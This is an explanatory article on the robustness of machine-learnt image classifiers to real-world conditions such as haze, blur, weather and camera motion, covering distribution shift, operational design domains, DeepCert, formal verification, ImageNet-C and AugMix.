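# Robustness of machine-learnt models to real-world situations

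## What robustness to real-world situations means

The robustness of a machine-learnt model is how well it maintains its required performance when its inputs vary within a stated range. Engineers care about it because models often do worse in use than in testing. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, give the example of a model that matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. In a later field study in Thailand, the model could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor.

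The lighting was an operating condition, a feature of the real situation that changes the input, and not an attack on the model. Other operating conditions include fog, low sun, a different scanner and a moved camera.

### What a test score measures

Most models in this field are trained by supervised learning. Developers collect examples, such as photographs of road signs, and attach the right answer (the label) to each. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The developers hold some examples back from training and later count how many of them the model gets right. Because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, the result is a fair estimate of how the model will do on more data from that source, but it is not evidence of how the model will do on data from other sources. Accuracy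 on unaltered test data from the same source as the training data is usually called clean accuracy.

A held-out test can also miss a fault that affects the whole data source. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) describes a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. This raises the score on held-out photographs from the same clinics, because they contain the ink too. The ink would be missing in use, because the model is supposed to help doctors judge a lesion before they have marked it.

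Then there is the trouble with averages. Suppose developers test a road-sign classifier on 10,000 photographs and sort the results by weather (the numbers are invented):

| Weather | Photographs | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8,000 | 7,840 | 98% |
| Rain | 1,500 | 1,410 | 94% |
| Fog | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,550 | 95.5% |

The classifier gets two in five signs wrong in fog. This has little effect on its overall accuracy because only one photograph in twenty is foggy; even perfect performance in fog would raise the average by just two points. The foggy photographs are a subgroup, a part of the data that shares some property and on which performance may differ from the average. Such gaps can be large in real data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying these failures, includes results for a model that classifies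 land use from satellite images with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

### Defining robustness

For Freiesleben and Grote, to call a model "robust" and leave it there is to say too little. Their definition has four parts. The target is the thing that should stay stable, usually performance in use. The modifier is the thing that varies, usually the data. The domain is the set of variations that count, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M over a domain D, with tolerance α, if

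d(T, T_m) ≤ α for every m in D,

where T_m is the target's value once the modifier has been set to m, and d measures the difference.

For the invented classifier, the baseline is accuracy in clear weather and the allowed loss is five points. Accuracy falls by four points in rain and 38 in fog, so the classifier is robust over a domain that contains only rain, but not over one that also includes fog. Fog's rarity does not matter, because the loss must stay within five points for every m. Weighting each condition by how often it occurs in use (its operational profile) gives a different quantity, closer to an expected failure rate.

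Ben Braiek and Khomh build on this definition, but they call a model robust if variations within a specified domain do not push its performance below a permitted level. Freiesleben and Grote instead limit how much performance may change, so a model can be robust under one definition and not the other. For example, a classifier that is right 60% of the time in clear weather and 58% in fog is very stable but too inaccurate for most uses. The robustness score, a common measure that divides accuracy on altered data by accuracy on clean data, has the same problem. A model that drops from 96% to 72% scores 0.75, while one that drops from 60% to 54% scores 0.90, even though the first is more accurate on both kinds of data.

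Freiesleben and Grote hold that it makes sense to analyse a model's robustness only once the model generalises well in the ordinary sense, with low error on new data from the training source. On this view, ordinary generalisation is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on wireless systems, requires both that a small disturbance cause only a small change in performance and that the loss from errors stay under a threshold for every condition in a stated set. The threshold matters most when deciding whether to put a system into use.

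### Natural variation and deliberate attack

Much robustness research is about adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to input changes that someone has designed to fool it. The classic example is a faint pattern of noise that no human viewer would notice. Researchers usually limit the size of the change as measured by an Lp norm, which combines the changes to all the pixels into a single number. The L∞ norm, for instance, is the largest change to any one pixel. They then ask whether any change below some small limit can alter the model's answer.

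Natural variation differs from this in two ways. Fog changes nearly every pixel, often by a lot, so a foggy photograph lies far outside the small neighbourhood that such a limit defines. Weather also changes images independently of the model's weak points, whereas an attacker searches for the worst possible change to a particular image.

A guarantee that a model withstands small pixel changes is poor evidence that it will withstand changes in the weather. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance on formal proofs about models, doubt that such guarantees support any useful safety claim, because the neighbourhoods of inputs they cover are arbitrary and nobody can list in advance all the inputs around which the model's answer should stay constant. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in companion guidance with the same title, point out that for a self-driving car, robustness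 to changes in image contrast is less meaningful than robustness to changes in the weather.

Researchers still concentrate on pixel limits, partly because these are easy to write down. Ben Braiek and Khomh note that most formal verification methods address norm-bounded changes, since "looks like fog" is hard to define mathematically. The available software has a similar focus. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) identified 28 open-source tools for testing robustness, most of them focused on attacks that alter a model's input. Only five had been under any development in the six months before January 2026.

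### What changes between training and use

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The remedy depends on what has shifted.

In the simplest case, called covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but the relation between inputs and outputs p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a model trained on daytime pictures may be used at night, when the pictures are darker but a stop sign is still a stop sign. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists some causes, including blurred cameras and more rain or fog than the designers expected.

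The mix of subgroups can also change while each subgroup stays the same. Move the invented classifier to a valley where 50% of photographs are foggy, 40% clear and 10% rainy. Its accuracy in each kind of weather is exactly as before, yet its average falls from 95.5% to 78.6%. To get the drop, multiply each subgroup's change in share by its error rate and add up:

(−0.40 × 2) + (−0.05 × 6) + (0.45 × 40) = 16.9 points.

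*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives the general result that the effect of a change in group proportions depends on how large the change is, how much the groups differ in risk (their average loss), and whether the change is towards the harder groups. If every group has the same risk, changing the proportions does no harm.

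Concept shift is a change in the relation between an input and its correct answer. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the redefinition of sepsis, when the criteria changed from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction. A patient with the same measurements could have sepsis under one definition but not the other.

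Data augmentation, the most common remedy for a shift, means adding altered or synthetic examples to the training data, labelled with the right answer. To prepare a model for haze, a developer can add haze to a copy of a stop sign photograph and keep the label, because a stop sign in haze is still a stop sign. Augmentation can also help when the mix of conditions changes. Extra foggy examples may bring accuracy in fog closer to accuracy in clear weather, so that overall accuracy depends less on how often it is foggy.

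Augmentation cannot help when the relation between inputs and labels has changed. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) simulates a shift in the inputs by transforming images and keeping their labels, as augmentation does, but simulates concept shift by changing the labels and keeping the images. After the redefinition of sepsis, an altered copy of an old patient record still carries the outdated label, so training on more copies reinforces the error. Somebody has to label cases under the new definition and retrain the model.

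Augmentation has limits even for shifts in the inputs. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) points out that developers must know that a shift exists and be able to imitate it, and that even then they have no guarantee that augmentation will work. They can fairly easily imitate another hospital's tissue stain, but not the differences in its patients, who may be older or have other illnesses.

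It can also be hard to tell which kind of shift has occurred. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs differ and reweight the data to correct for it, but this has little effect. The model fails because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same reading no longer means the same thing, and the solution is to calibrate the instruments. They say that mixed shifts like this are more common than not in healthcare. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) observes that most shifts in image recognition are in the inputs, because people label different images consistently, whereas in tabular data the relation between inputs and outcomes often changes because important variables are missing. This partly explains why augmentation is so prominent in work on images.

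Robust training changes the objective, with or without changing the data. Ordinary training minimises the average error, whereas group-robust training, as *ProME* (2026) describes it, minimises the error of the worst group. Suppose an adjustment to the invented classifier would cut its error rate in fog from 40% to 30% and raise its error rate in clear weather from 2% to 3%. Total errors would rise from 450 to 480, so ordinary training would not make the adjustment. Group-robust training would, because the error rate falls in fog, the worst group. Other forms of robust training minimise the error under the worst alteration of each input. Wang and colleagues, who use the term more broadly to include augmentation, warn that robustness commonly involves some loss of performance in normal conditions and extra computation.

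### Three tasks and a stated domain

Work on robustness consists of three tasks: finding a model's weaknesses, improving the model, and arguing that there is enough evidence to justify using it. Freiesleben and Grote illustrate the difference between the first two with the example of a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Running the finished model on images from several makes of X-ray machine tests it for weaknesses. If it does badly on some of them, retraining it with altered image backgrounds is an attempt to improve it, and produces a new model that also needs testing.

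Arguing that a model is good enough is a separate task from improving it, because an improved model may still fall short. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, call this task assurance, which means producing evidence that a model is sufficiently safe for its intended use. Part of that evidence comes from verification data, which the developers do not see during training. In safety-critical industries, the evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context.

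The tasks can undermine one another. Ben Braiek and Khomh note that if developers augment their training data with changes in brightness and then test with changes in brightness, a good result shows only that the model copes with variation they foresaw. They add that finding no failures in a set of tests does not guarantee robustness.

Any argument that a model is robust needs to state the range of conditions it covers. Freiesleben and Grote appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that for any model there is some distribution of data on which its performance drops. Calling a model robust without giving a range is therefore always false. For automated vehicles, the range is called the operational design domain (ODD), which is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to operate, such as types of road, weather and times of day. ISO (2023) publishes a standard for specifying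 an ODD, and engineers now use the term for other autonomous systems as well.

The invented classifier meets a requirement of 90% accuracy in every condition if its ODD covers only clear weather and rain, but fails if the ODD also includes fog. Narrowing the ODD is thus a legitimate way to make a claim true, but it creates new work. Hawkins, in *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, gives the example of cameras that work poorly when bright sunlight strikes them at a low angle. Once the makers have written that limit into the ODD, they must show that the vehicle is safe within the stated conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control to a driver. The detection is usually done by a run-time monitor, a component that watches the model in use and warns or intervenes when its output may be unreliable.

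Detection is needed because vehicles do leave their ODDs. BSI (2023), the British standards body, uses the separate term "target operational domain" for the conditions a system may experience where it is deployed, and notes that some of these may lie outside the ODD. Training data can also leave gaps inside the ODD. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare traffic sign that belongs to the ODD but appears in too few training images for the model to learn it. The worst gap may be a condition that nobody wrote down. Hawkins warns that if the ODD omits something important, the whole assurance process may miss it, and the hazard then first appears on the road.

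## Traffic signs in haze and the DeepCert method

An ODD that includes fog is not much use unless it limits how thick the fog may be, and to set that limit an engineer has to know how much haze makes the model fail. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for measuring this in image classifiers. The method adds haze or another operating condition to each test image at a perturbation level ε between 0 and 1, and searches for the level at which the model's classification changes from right to wrong. Repeating the search over a test set gives a curve of the model's accuracy against ε.

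### Formulas for haze, contrast and blur

A colour image consists of three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, which here run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). Haze mixes each number with the colour of the haze:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC,

where x is the original value, x′ the new one and C the haze colour. At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a solid block of colour. For white haze, C = 1, so at ε = 0.5 a dark pixel of value 0.2 becomes 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. A bright pixel of 0.8 becomes 0.9. The difference between the two pixels has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.3, which is why the digits on a hazy sign are hard to read.

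The formula assumes uniform haze. Real haze hides distant things more than near ones, but this matters little for a close crop of a flat sign because every part of the sign is about equally far from the camera. A bigger limitation is that ε is only a proxy for haze density and has no fixed conversion into metres of visibility.

The contrast formula makes bright parts of the image brighter and dark parts darker, as can happen when a camera with a fixed aperture faces a scene with an extreme range of light:

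x′ = max(0, min(1, (x − 0.5ε) / (1 − ε))).

At ε = 0.5, a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.7. The pixel of 0.2 would become −0.1, so the formula sets it to 0. Every pixel below 0.25 turns black and every pixel above 0.75 turns white, so detail within those areas disappears.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood:

x′(i, j) = Σₖ Σₗ α(k, l) · x(i + k, j + l),

where k and l count pixels away from the centre. The weights α add up to 1 and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve whose width is proportional to ε. This imitates a lens that is out of focus or has grease or water on it.

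### Searching for the failure level

DeepCert first runs the model on the unaltered image. If the answer is wrong, the failure level is zero. Otherwise, the search starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and tests the midpoint. If the model is right there, the midpoint becomes the lower end of the new interval, and if it is wrong, the upper end. The search then tests the midpoint of the new interval.

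Suppose a model classifies a sign correctly up to ε = 0.622 and wrongly above that. It is right at 0.5, so the failure level is between 0.5 and 1. It is wrong at 0.75 and 0.625, which narrows the interval to between 0.5 and 0.625. After nine tests, the interval runs from 0.621 to 0.623.

Each test halves the interval, so after n tests its width is 1/2ⁿ. Paterson and colleagues stop when the width drops below 0.002. This takes nine tests, since eight leave a width of 1/256 (about 0.0039) and nine leave 1/512 (about 0.00195). Testing every level at that spacing would take around 512 runs of the model per image.

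The saving relies on the assumption that if haze is thick enough to cause a mistake, thicker haze will cause one too. This is usually true, but not always.

### Six models for reading speed signs

Paterson and colleagues tested the method on photographs from the German Traffic Sign benchmark, each 32 × 32 pixels. They used seven classes of speed sign, from 30 to 120 km/h, with 11,220 photographs for training and 4,110 for testing. They built six neural networks at three levels of complexity. The four simpler ones contain only ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The other two are convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image.

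| Model | Type | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Small, ReLU only | 0.816 |
| 1B | Small, ReLU only | 0.847 |
| 2A | Large, ReLU only | 0.868 |
| 2B | Large, ReLU only | 0.866 |
| 3A | Convolutional | 0.988 |
| 3B | Convolutional | 0.984 |

A developer would pick 3A based on clean accuracy alone. But 3B becomes more accurate once haze reaches an ε of about 0.7, when the difference between any two pixels has fallen to 30% of its original value. Of the four simpler models, 2A is the best on clear images, but its accuracy falls so quickly that others beat it in even a little haze.

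A good result in haze also does not carry over to other conditions. Model 2B copes relatively well with haze but poorly with changes in contrast, and 3B handles contrast better than 3A. In a second experiment, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle), convolutional networks were far more accurate than simpler ones under most conditions, but less accurate once blur exceeded 0.7.

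The gap in clean accuracy between 3A and 3B is about 16 photographs out of 4,110. Because the experiment used only one trained copy of each model, it can show that this copy of 3B is better in thick haze, but not that another copy trained the same way would be.

### Choosing a model or gathering data

The choice between 3A and 3B depends on the operational profile. If haze above 0.7 is very rare, or the ODD excludes it, 3A makes slightly fewer mistakes. If thick haze is common, 3B may be preferable. Paterson and colleagues also suggest fitting a sensor that estimates the haze and switching models at the crossover. The sensor could also fail, and there would need to be a way to match its readings to ε.

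Separate curves for each class show which classes a model handles poorly. Model 3B tolerates more haze than 3A on class 0 signs but less on class 3, where it misclassifies some signs in light haze that 3A classifies correctly. An engineer who wants to use 3B can check whether those signs share a feature, such as a dark background, and then collect more training photographs like them or add a safeguard for when the model is in use.

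The class 1 curve is misleading on its own. Accuracy on this class hardly drops in haze with either convolutional model because both models assign a solid block of haze colour to class 1. When haze completely hides a sign, they therefore classify it as class 1, whatever the sign is. The engineer needs to see which wrong answers a model gives as well as how often it is wrong. The system needs a way to reject images with no readable sign, which more photographs of class 1 would not provide.

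DeepCert also produces counterexamples, altered images that the model gets wrong. Paterson and colleagues show one for each class, at that class's average failure level, beside the original photograph. These images partly make up for the lack of a physical unit for ε, because somebody who knows the roads can judge from them whether haze like that occurs in normal driving. If a person can still read the sign easily, the model probably needs improving, but if nobody could read it, a better classifier may not solve the problem.

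The DeepCert website provides the code and trained models, so other developers can run the same search on their own classifiers, for instance to produce evidence for a safety case.

### Testing one level and proving a whole range

A test at ε = 0.5 shows what the model does at 0.5. It proves nothing about 0.3, because a neural network's answer can change back and forth as its input changes steadily. To cover every level in a range, Paterson and colleagues use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model meets a requirement. They extended Marabou, a program for solving such problems, so that it accepts the haze formula. For a given image and a maximum haze level p, Marabou receives four constraints:

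1. The outputs Y are what the model computes from the inputs X.
2. The haze level ε is between 0 and p.
3. Every input value equals (1 − ε)x + εC, where x is the value in the original image.
4. At least one wrong class has a score as high as the correct class, or higher.

Marabou then searches for values that satisfy all four constraints. If it finds some, they include a haze level at which the model can fail. If it proves that there are none, no such level exists between 0 and p. The proof applies only to one image, one model and this formula for haze, so it does not cover another photograph of the same sign, or patchy fog.

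With formal verification, the binary search also no longer needs to assume that a model stays wrong once it first fails as p rises. The model may become right again at a higher p, but verification checks whether it fails *anywhere up to* p, so a failure at one value counts for every larger p too.

Paterson and colleagues ran Marabou on 30 photographs of speed signs with each of the two smallest models, 1A and 1B, and every failure level matched the one from testing. On CIFAR-10, they found an exception, a photograph of a truck. The model classifies it correctly in very light haze, as a car at ε = 0.0723, correctly again by 0.18, and as a bird at 0.365. Testing gave a failure level of 0.365, five times too high. The model was wrong at 0.5 and right at 0.25, so the search tested no levels below 0.25 and missed the first mistake.

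One exception in a few dozen images suggests that testing is good enough for comparing models, since an occasional error in a failure level has little effect on the curve. A claim that a model never fails below some level of haze needs a proof, but proofs were available only for the weakest models. The two CIFAR-10 models checked with Marabou have clean accuracies below 50%, and neither convolutional speed-sign model was checked with it.

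The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, which each have two modes, positive and zero. Once the modes are fixed, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse, but n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes. A solver can rule out most of these without checking each one, but the work still tends to grow quickly with the size of the network. The haze formula adds little difficulty because, for a fixed original image, each pixel changes in proportion to ε. The formulas for contrast and blur are not linear in ε, and DeepCert tests these two conditions rather than formally verifying them.

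### Pixel limits and haze can disagree

The same solver can find a model's pixel limit, the smallest L∞ change to an image that makes the model misclassify it. Paterson and colleagues compare this limit with the haze level at which the model fails for selected photographs. A higher number on either measure means a more robust model.

| Photograph | 1A, pixel limit | 1A, haze | 1B, pixel limit | 1B, haze |
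|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.623 | 0.006 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.002 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.006 | 0.752 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.830 | 0.010 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.764 | 0.010 | 0.713 |
| 15 | 0.010 | 0.760 | 0.010 | 0.810 |

On photograph 4, model 1B is three times as robust as 1A by the pixel limit, the usual adversarial measure, but 1A withstands more haze. Choosing between them by the pixel limit would therefore give the wrong model for a foggy road. The same reversal occurs on photograph 52. On photograph 114, the two models have equal pixel limits, but 1A withstands twice as much haze.

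The ties are weaker evidence than the reversals because the search finds each value only to within about 0.002. If two models both score 0.002, one's true pixel limit could still be several times the other's. The reversal on photograph 4 is larger than this error. These are selected photographs, so they show that the two measures can disagree but not how often.

The table also shows how much the two kinds of change differ in size. An attacker can fool model 1A on photograph 4 with a change of 0.002, about half of one brightness step in an ordinary 256-level image file, whereas haze has to remove over 60% of the image's contrast to do the same.

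### From haze to blur and camera shake

Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, extend formal proofs to blur, sharpening and camera shake. They get round the awkward blur formula by fading from the sharp image to a fully blurred one:

x′ = (1 − z)x + zb,

where b is the pixel's value in the blurred image and z is the strength, from 0 to 1. This is the haze formula with the blurred image in place of the haze colour, and so it is linear in z. Take a pixel of 0.2 whose two diagonal neighbours are both 0.8. Camera shake along that diagonal averages the three, so b = 0.6, and at half strength the pixel becomes 0.4.

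They build this formula into an extra layer at the front of the network. The verifier then handles a network with only one input, z, however many pixels the image has. It can cut the range of z into short pieces and verify each in turn. An earlier method by other researchers covered every possible blur of a given size at once by letting each pixel vary independently between the darkest and brightest values around it. When Brückner and Lomuscio tried that method on their networks, it did not prove any image robust.

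Their largest network is a ResNet18, a standard convolutional design, with 11.7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They took 50 CIFAR-10 images that it classifies correctly and counted how many they could prove robust for every strength from 0 up to a maximum:

| Change | 3 × 3 pixels, up to 0.2 | 3 × 3 pixels, up to 1 | 9 × 9 pixels, up to 0.2 | 9 × 9 pixels, up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
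| Box blur (a plain average) | 46 | 32 | 46 | 10 |
| Camera shake at 45° | 46 | 40 | 46 | 17 |
| Sharpening | 46 | 46 | 46 | 40 |

The verifier found a counterexample for all the other images, and no run hit the 30-minute limit. Blurring over 9 × 9 pixels is severe in an image 32 pixels wide, so the low numbers on the right are to be expected. Strength and blur size affected the outcome more than network size did.

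The direction of camera shake can also matter. On networks that read handwritten digits, Brückner and Lomuscio proved 36 of 45 images robust to the strongest shake at 90° but only 13 at 135°. A developer who tested only one direction could easily miss this difference. The proofs cover a fade from the sharp image to the blurred one, rather than a gradually widening blur. At half strength the faded image looks like a double exposure, so a proof for 9 × 9 blur does not automatically cover 5 × 5 blur.

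### Camera movement, sensors and weather

A moving camera is harder to handle because pixels shift position as well as changing value. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) covers flat objects such as road signs and runways, whose appearance from a new position can be calculated with an exact geometric formula. As the camera turns, a pixel's value follows an irregular curve. The method encloses this curve between straight-line segments, using a limit on how steeply the curve can rise or fall to guarantee that it stays between them, and passes the segments to a verifier.

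They tried rotations of up to 5° and shifts of up to a metre on 100 traffic-sign images, and could not prove the model's answer stable for any of them. Many of these runs timed out, which leaves open whether the model is robust in those cases. They also examined a classifier that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible, and proved it robust to a 10 cm shift on 16% of test images and to a 1° rotation on 1%. Its developers had not trained it for robustness, so these figures reflect ordinary training more than what is achievable.

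Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, work with an airborne system that detects wildfires in infrared images. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, so how it appears depends mostly on blur in the sensor, which varies slightly from one unit to the next. The manufacturer's formula for this blur is too complicated for a verifier, so the team trained a small neural network to imitate it, checked that the network's errors were below the sensor's noise, and joined it to the front of the detector. Four quantities can vary: the fire's horizontal and vertical position within the pixel, the amount of blur and the fire's intensity.

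The detector has only 92,481 parameters, under a hundredth of the ResNet18's, but the verifier still reached its four-hour limit on 1,251 of the 2,011 background images. It proved detection reliable on 548 and found counterexamples on 212. A simpler check varied only the fire's intensity, and every run finished within five minutes. It tested whether a stronger fire could ever lower the detector's confidence, and found that this could happen on 877 images. The engineers trace such failures to particular backgrounds and use them to decide what training data to add.

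No manufacturer's formula describes snow or rain. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that a trained network generate the altered images here as well, and acknowledges that the formal guarantee is only as good as the generator. Refaeli and colleagues could compare their imitation with a function supported by laboratory measurements, but a snow generator has no equally clear standard of comparison. A proof may therefore hold for every image the generator can produce and still not cover real snow.

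### Which network sizes can be verified

As of 2026, published methods can prove robustness to realistic image changes for networks of about ten million parameters, if the images are small and a single number controls the change. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports checking driving networks, including a ResNet18, in less than a second for brightness changes of up to 50% either way. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) proves robustness to geometric changes on TinyImageNet, whose images have four times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's, without specially training the networks. When four numbers can vary, as with the wildfire detector, even a network of 100,000 parameters can be too large to verify.

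*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists a network with 138 million parameters among the competition's problems, but this does not mean that any program solved it. The problems for that network also concern pixel limits, not weather. Another set of problems uses two vision transformers, a design common in current image models. Its proposers kept each below 80,000 parameters because the design is hard to verify. The organisers also found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples caused a failure on one computer but not on another. A proof about a network may therefore need a margin for rounding before it applies to the chip in a vehicle.

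For bigger systems, engineers can still search for the worst case without proving they have found it. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) does this for an aircraft landing system built on YOLOv8-Pose, a network that locates key points in an image. Within ten rounds, the search cuts the range of conditions that could contain the worst case by over 80%. The plan is to give the remaining region to an exact verifier, which could not have handled the whole range.

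## Corrupted photographs, ImageNet-C and AugMix

DeepCert lets the engineer choose which operating conditions to test and how strongly to apply them. This suits an engineer with a particular ODD in mind, but research groups that choose differently cannot compare their results. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) addressed this by introducing ImageNet-C, a fixed set of altered photographs on which anyone can test an image classifier. It became the standard test of its kind, and researchers designed many later augmentation methods with it in mind.

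### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

ImageNet is a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, with another 50,000 for validation. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption to the validation photographs:

| Group | Corruptions | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, electronic noise, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a moving camera |
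| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting, enlargement, file compression |

Each type of corruption comes in five severities, from hardly noticeable to very destructive, so every photograph has 75 altered versions. The fog is more varied than DeepCert's even haze because a random algorithm generates a different cloud over each photograph.

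The aim is to estimate a model's average accuracy over corruptions:

E_c[P(f(c(x)) = y)],

where c is a corruption picked at random, x a photograph, y its correct label and f the model. Ideally, each corruption would come up as often as it does in actual use. ImageNet-C instead gives all 15 types equal weight, so snow counts for as much as JPEG compression, even for a camera that will never see snow.

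### Mean corruption error

Fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does, which makes raw error rates hard to compare across corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE_c = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

where E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. Here is the calculation for two corruptions, with invented error rates:

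| Corruption | Model's errors (%) | Sum | AlexNet's errors (%) | Sum | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 32, 40, 50, 62, 76 | 260 | 64, 72, 80, 88, 96 | 400 | 65% |
| Gaussian noise | 40, 54, 70, 82, 84 | 330 | 70, 82, 92, 97, 99 | 440 | 75% |

The mean of the two is 70%, which measures the model's errors relative to AlexNet's. The model's own error rate on these images is 59%.

A model can also have a low mCE because it classifies all photographs better, including clean ones. To separate this from robustness to corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative mCE, which first subtracts each network's clean error from its error at every severity. Suppose the clean errors are 24% for the model and 44% for AlexNet. The relative figure is then (260 − 120) / (400 − 220) = 78% for fog and (330 − 120) / (440 − 220) = 95% for noise. Much of the model's advantage over AlexNet on noisy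 photographs therefore comes from its lower error on clean ones.

ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, has a clean error of 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%, and an mCE of 76.7%. Its relative mCE is 105.0%, so its accuracy drops slightly more than AlexNet's when images are corrupted. Years of progress on clean photographs had produced models that made fewer mistakes on corrupted ones, mostly because they made fewer mistakes in general. Some larger designs did better on both measures. ResNeXt-101, for example, reached an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

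Anyone can get a good score on ImageNet-C by training on the same 15 corruptions, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this and ask researchers who do it to say so. They also provide four extra corruptions, such as spatter on the lens, for use during development. This is like keeping verification data away from developers, except that developers are asked not to train on certain kinds of alteration.

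### How AugMix alters a photograph

The rule leaves researchers with the problem of preparing a model for alterations it has never seen. Networks tend to memorise the particular distortions in their training data, so that training on one kind of blur may not help with another. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, tried to prevent memorisation by making the alterations extremely varied. Applying many operations in a row would give variety, but it soon produces images that look like nothing a camera would record. AugMix keeps the result closer to the original by averaging:

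1. Choose between one and three operations at random and apply them to the photograph in sequence. The operations include rotating it, shifting it sideways and reducing the number of brightness levels, and most have a random strength.
2. Repeat this from the original photograph until there are three altered copies, x₁, x₂ and x₃.
3. Average the copies pixel by pixel, using random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1.
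4. Blend the average with the original photograph x, using another random number m between 0 and 1:

x′ = mx + (1 − m)(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃).

For example, suppose a pixel has the value 0.4 in the original image and 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 in the three copies. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average of the copies is 0.56. If m is 0.25, the final value is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.56 = 0.52.

For each photograph, AugMix makes two such mixtures and trains the network to minimise

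L(p, y) + λ · JS(p; p₁; p₂).

Here p is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for the original photograph, and p₁ and p₂ are the lists for the two mixtures. The first term is the ordinary loss, which penalises a wrong answer on the original. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which penalises the network for giving different probabilities for the three versions of the same photograph. The number λ is the weight of this second term. Unlike in ordinary augmentation, the loss never compares the mixtures with the label directly.

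To compute the divergence, average the three lists to get M, measure how far each list is from M, and average the results:

JS = ⅓(KL[p‖M] + KL[p₁‖M] + KL[p₂‖M]),

where KL[p‖M] is the sum over classes of p × ln(p/M). Suppose there are only two classes and the network gives "stop sign" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for the three versions. Then M is 0.6 and the divergence is about 0.137. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, it is only about 0.007. A network could bring it to zero by giving the same answer to every photograph, but the first term would then be large.

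### AugMix's results against simpler methods

Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with AugMix and with several alternatives. Their 2019 results on ImageNet-C were:

| Training | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 80.6% |
| Random policy | 23.6% | 76.1% |
| Noise in random patches | 24.5% | 74.3% |
| Restyled photographs | 27.2% | 73.3% |
| AutoAugment | 22.8% | 72.7% |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 68.4% |
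| AugMix and restyled photographs | 25.2% | 64.9% |

AutoAugment uses a set of rules for choosing operations, called a policy, that a search procedure has tuned for clean accuracy. The random policy draws from the same operations without tuning. Restyling repaints photographs in other visual styles so that the network relies less on texture. It lowers the mCE but raises the clean error, whereas AugMix lowers both.

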